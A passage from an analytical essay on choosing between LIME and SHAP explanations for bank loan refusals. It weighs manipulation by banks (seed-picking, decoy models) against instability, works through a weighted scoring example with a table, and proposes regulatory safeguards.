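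Which problem does more harm overall depends partly on how common manipulation is. Let $p$ be the share of explanations that come from manipulating providers, $a$ the share of those attacks that succeed, and $u$ the share of honest explanations that give the wrong main reason because of random sampling. If the average harm from each successful attack is $H_m$ and from each honest error $H_i$, manipulation does more harm when

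$$p\,a\,H_m>(1-p)\,u\,H_i .$$

With invented figures of 2% for $p$, 100% for $a$ and 20% for $u$, a manipulated explanation would have to do almost ten times as much harm as an accidental error for manipulability to count for more. It might, because a hidden policy of refusing women can continue for years, while a wrong reason may only waste some of one applicant's effort. But the experiments on manipulation only show what is possible. They don't measure how often banks do it, and without an estimate of $p$ nobody can say which side of the inequality is larger. The value of $p$ could also rise once regulators start to rely on explanations, because banks would then gain more by fooling them.

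Another objection is that attacks need access. An attacker typically needs the network's weights to redirect the explanation of a photo, and a loan applicant with 16 entries on a form has little room for changes that would go unnoticed. There is therefore little reason to worry about attacks by applicants, but the bank could still manipulate explanations because it has the weights, the background data and the explanation program.

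Finally, resistance to manipulation can help people choose between methods if it isn't graded too coarsely. Every method fails under Warnecke and colleagues' robustness grades, so those grades can't separate them, but measured attack success rates do differ between methods, at least for some attacks. A regulator would also want to know that every method fails, even if this didn't affect the ranking.

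For refusal letters, manipulability seems to deserve more weight than instability. The bank has a motive to manipulate the explanation and full access to do so, and the applicant can't check the result. An honest bank can also reduce instability by paying for more computing time, but that doesn't stop a dishonest bank from manipulating the explanation. When the same bank's engineers use SHAP to debug the model, instability matters more, because they have no reason to deceive themselves but could waste a week investigating a feature that a second run would not have shown.

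### Running the method until it gives a convenient answer

Instability makes manipulation easier, though the argument so far has treated the two problems as separate. Goethals and colleagues point out that a provider can rerun a method such as LIME until it returns an explanation the provider likes. The provider doesn't have to change the model, the data or the settings.

If a single run leaves an unwelcome feature out of the letter with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent runs leaves it out is

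$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

Suppose $q$ is 5%. This would probably count as quite good on a stability test, and an honest bank would mislead one applicant in 20. A dishonest bank that tries 50 runs has a 92% chance of getting the letter it wants. At ten seconds per run, roughly what SHAP took per borrower in one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, the 50 runs take about eight minutes. The bank could then publish the random seed, and anyone who repeated the calculation with that seed would get the same explanation.

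The trick can only produce explanations that the method sometimes gives anyway, so it works best when several features are nearly tied. With the plain COMPAS model, which decided by race alone, rerunning LIME would be very unlikely to push race out of first place, so a company that wanted to hide the model's use of race would need a deceptive model.

A perfectly stable method can still be easy to manipulate. Integrated Gradients gives the same result every time, yet Dombrowski and colleagues could make it highlight whatever they chose by altering the photo. A provider can also manipulate the explanation by changing the method's baseline.

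So even someone who cares only about manipulation should give stability some weight in an adversarial setting. As a simple safeguard, a regulator could make the bank use a seed it doesn't control, such as a number published after the day's decisions. This would prevent the bank from picking a run, though the applicant might still get an unlucky one. Also requiring an average over many runs would mostly solve that problem.

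### A worked example with weights

A simple formula shows how much the weights can matter:

$$\text{Score}=w\,R+(1-w)\,S$$

Here $S$ is a method's stability, $R$ is its resistance to manipulation, and $w$ is the weight on resistance, between 0 and 1. The example is only illustrative because the figures come from different tasks. The stability scores, 0.353 for LIME and 0.279 for SHAP, are the averages from Warnecke and colleagues' malware and software-flaw detectors. Resistance is the share of attacked cases in the decoy experiments in which race or gender still ranked first.

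At $w=0$ only stability counts, and LIME wins. SHAP overtakes it when

$$w>\frac{S_{\text{LIME}}-S_{\text{SHAP}}}{(S_{\text{LIME}}-S_{\text{SHAP}})+(R_{\text{SHAP}}-R_{\text{LIME}})} .$$

For COMPAS with two decoys, SHAP's resistance in the 2020 experiment was 0.33 and LIME's was about 0. The difference in stability is 0.074, so SHAP overtakes LIME at $0.074/(0.074+0.33)$, or about 0.18. With one decoy, SHAP's resistance was 0.16 and LIME's was 0, which moves the crossover point to 0.32. For German Credit, SHAP's resistance was 0.15 and LIME's was 0.09, which moves it to 0.55.

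The table adds the remaining dataset and repeats the calculation with the figures from Rawal and colleagues, who ran the attacks again in 2026.

| Dataset | Decoys | Weight at which SHAP overtakes LIME, 2020 figures | Same, 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 1 | never | 0.65 |
| Communities and Crime | 2 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
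| German Credit | 1 | 0.55 | never |

A regulator who gave equal weight to resistance and stability would choose SHAP in three of the five rows with the 2020 attack figures but in only one with the 2026 figures. Her choice depends at least as much on whose figures she uses as on the weight she picks.

The stability figures are no more reliable. When Shreekumar and colleagues repeated the top-10 overlap test, SHAP was more stable than LIME on all five of their datasets. With stability scores in that order, SHAP would lead in every row of the table that gave stability any weight, whichever year's attack figures were used, because its resistance to manipulation was never lower than LIME's.

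The formula also has a flaw that no choice of weight can fix. A program that ignored the model and always ranked race or gender as the most important feature would have a resistance of 1 and a stability of 1, so it would score higher than every real method. It would also make every bank look discriminatory, including those whose models are fair. Any such score therefore needs a separate test of faithfulness, on fair models as well as models built to hide discrimination.

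El-Mahmoud and colleagues' rule would instead require adequate evidence on each criterion separately. If "adequate" meant a score of at least 0.5 on both resistance and stability, LIME and SHAP would fail in every row of the table. The bank would then have to find another way to explain its refusals or use a model that people can read directly.
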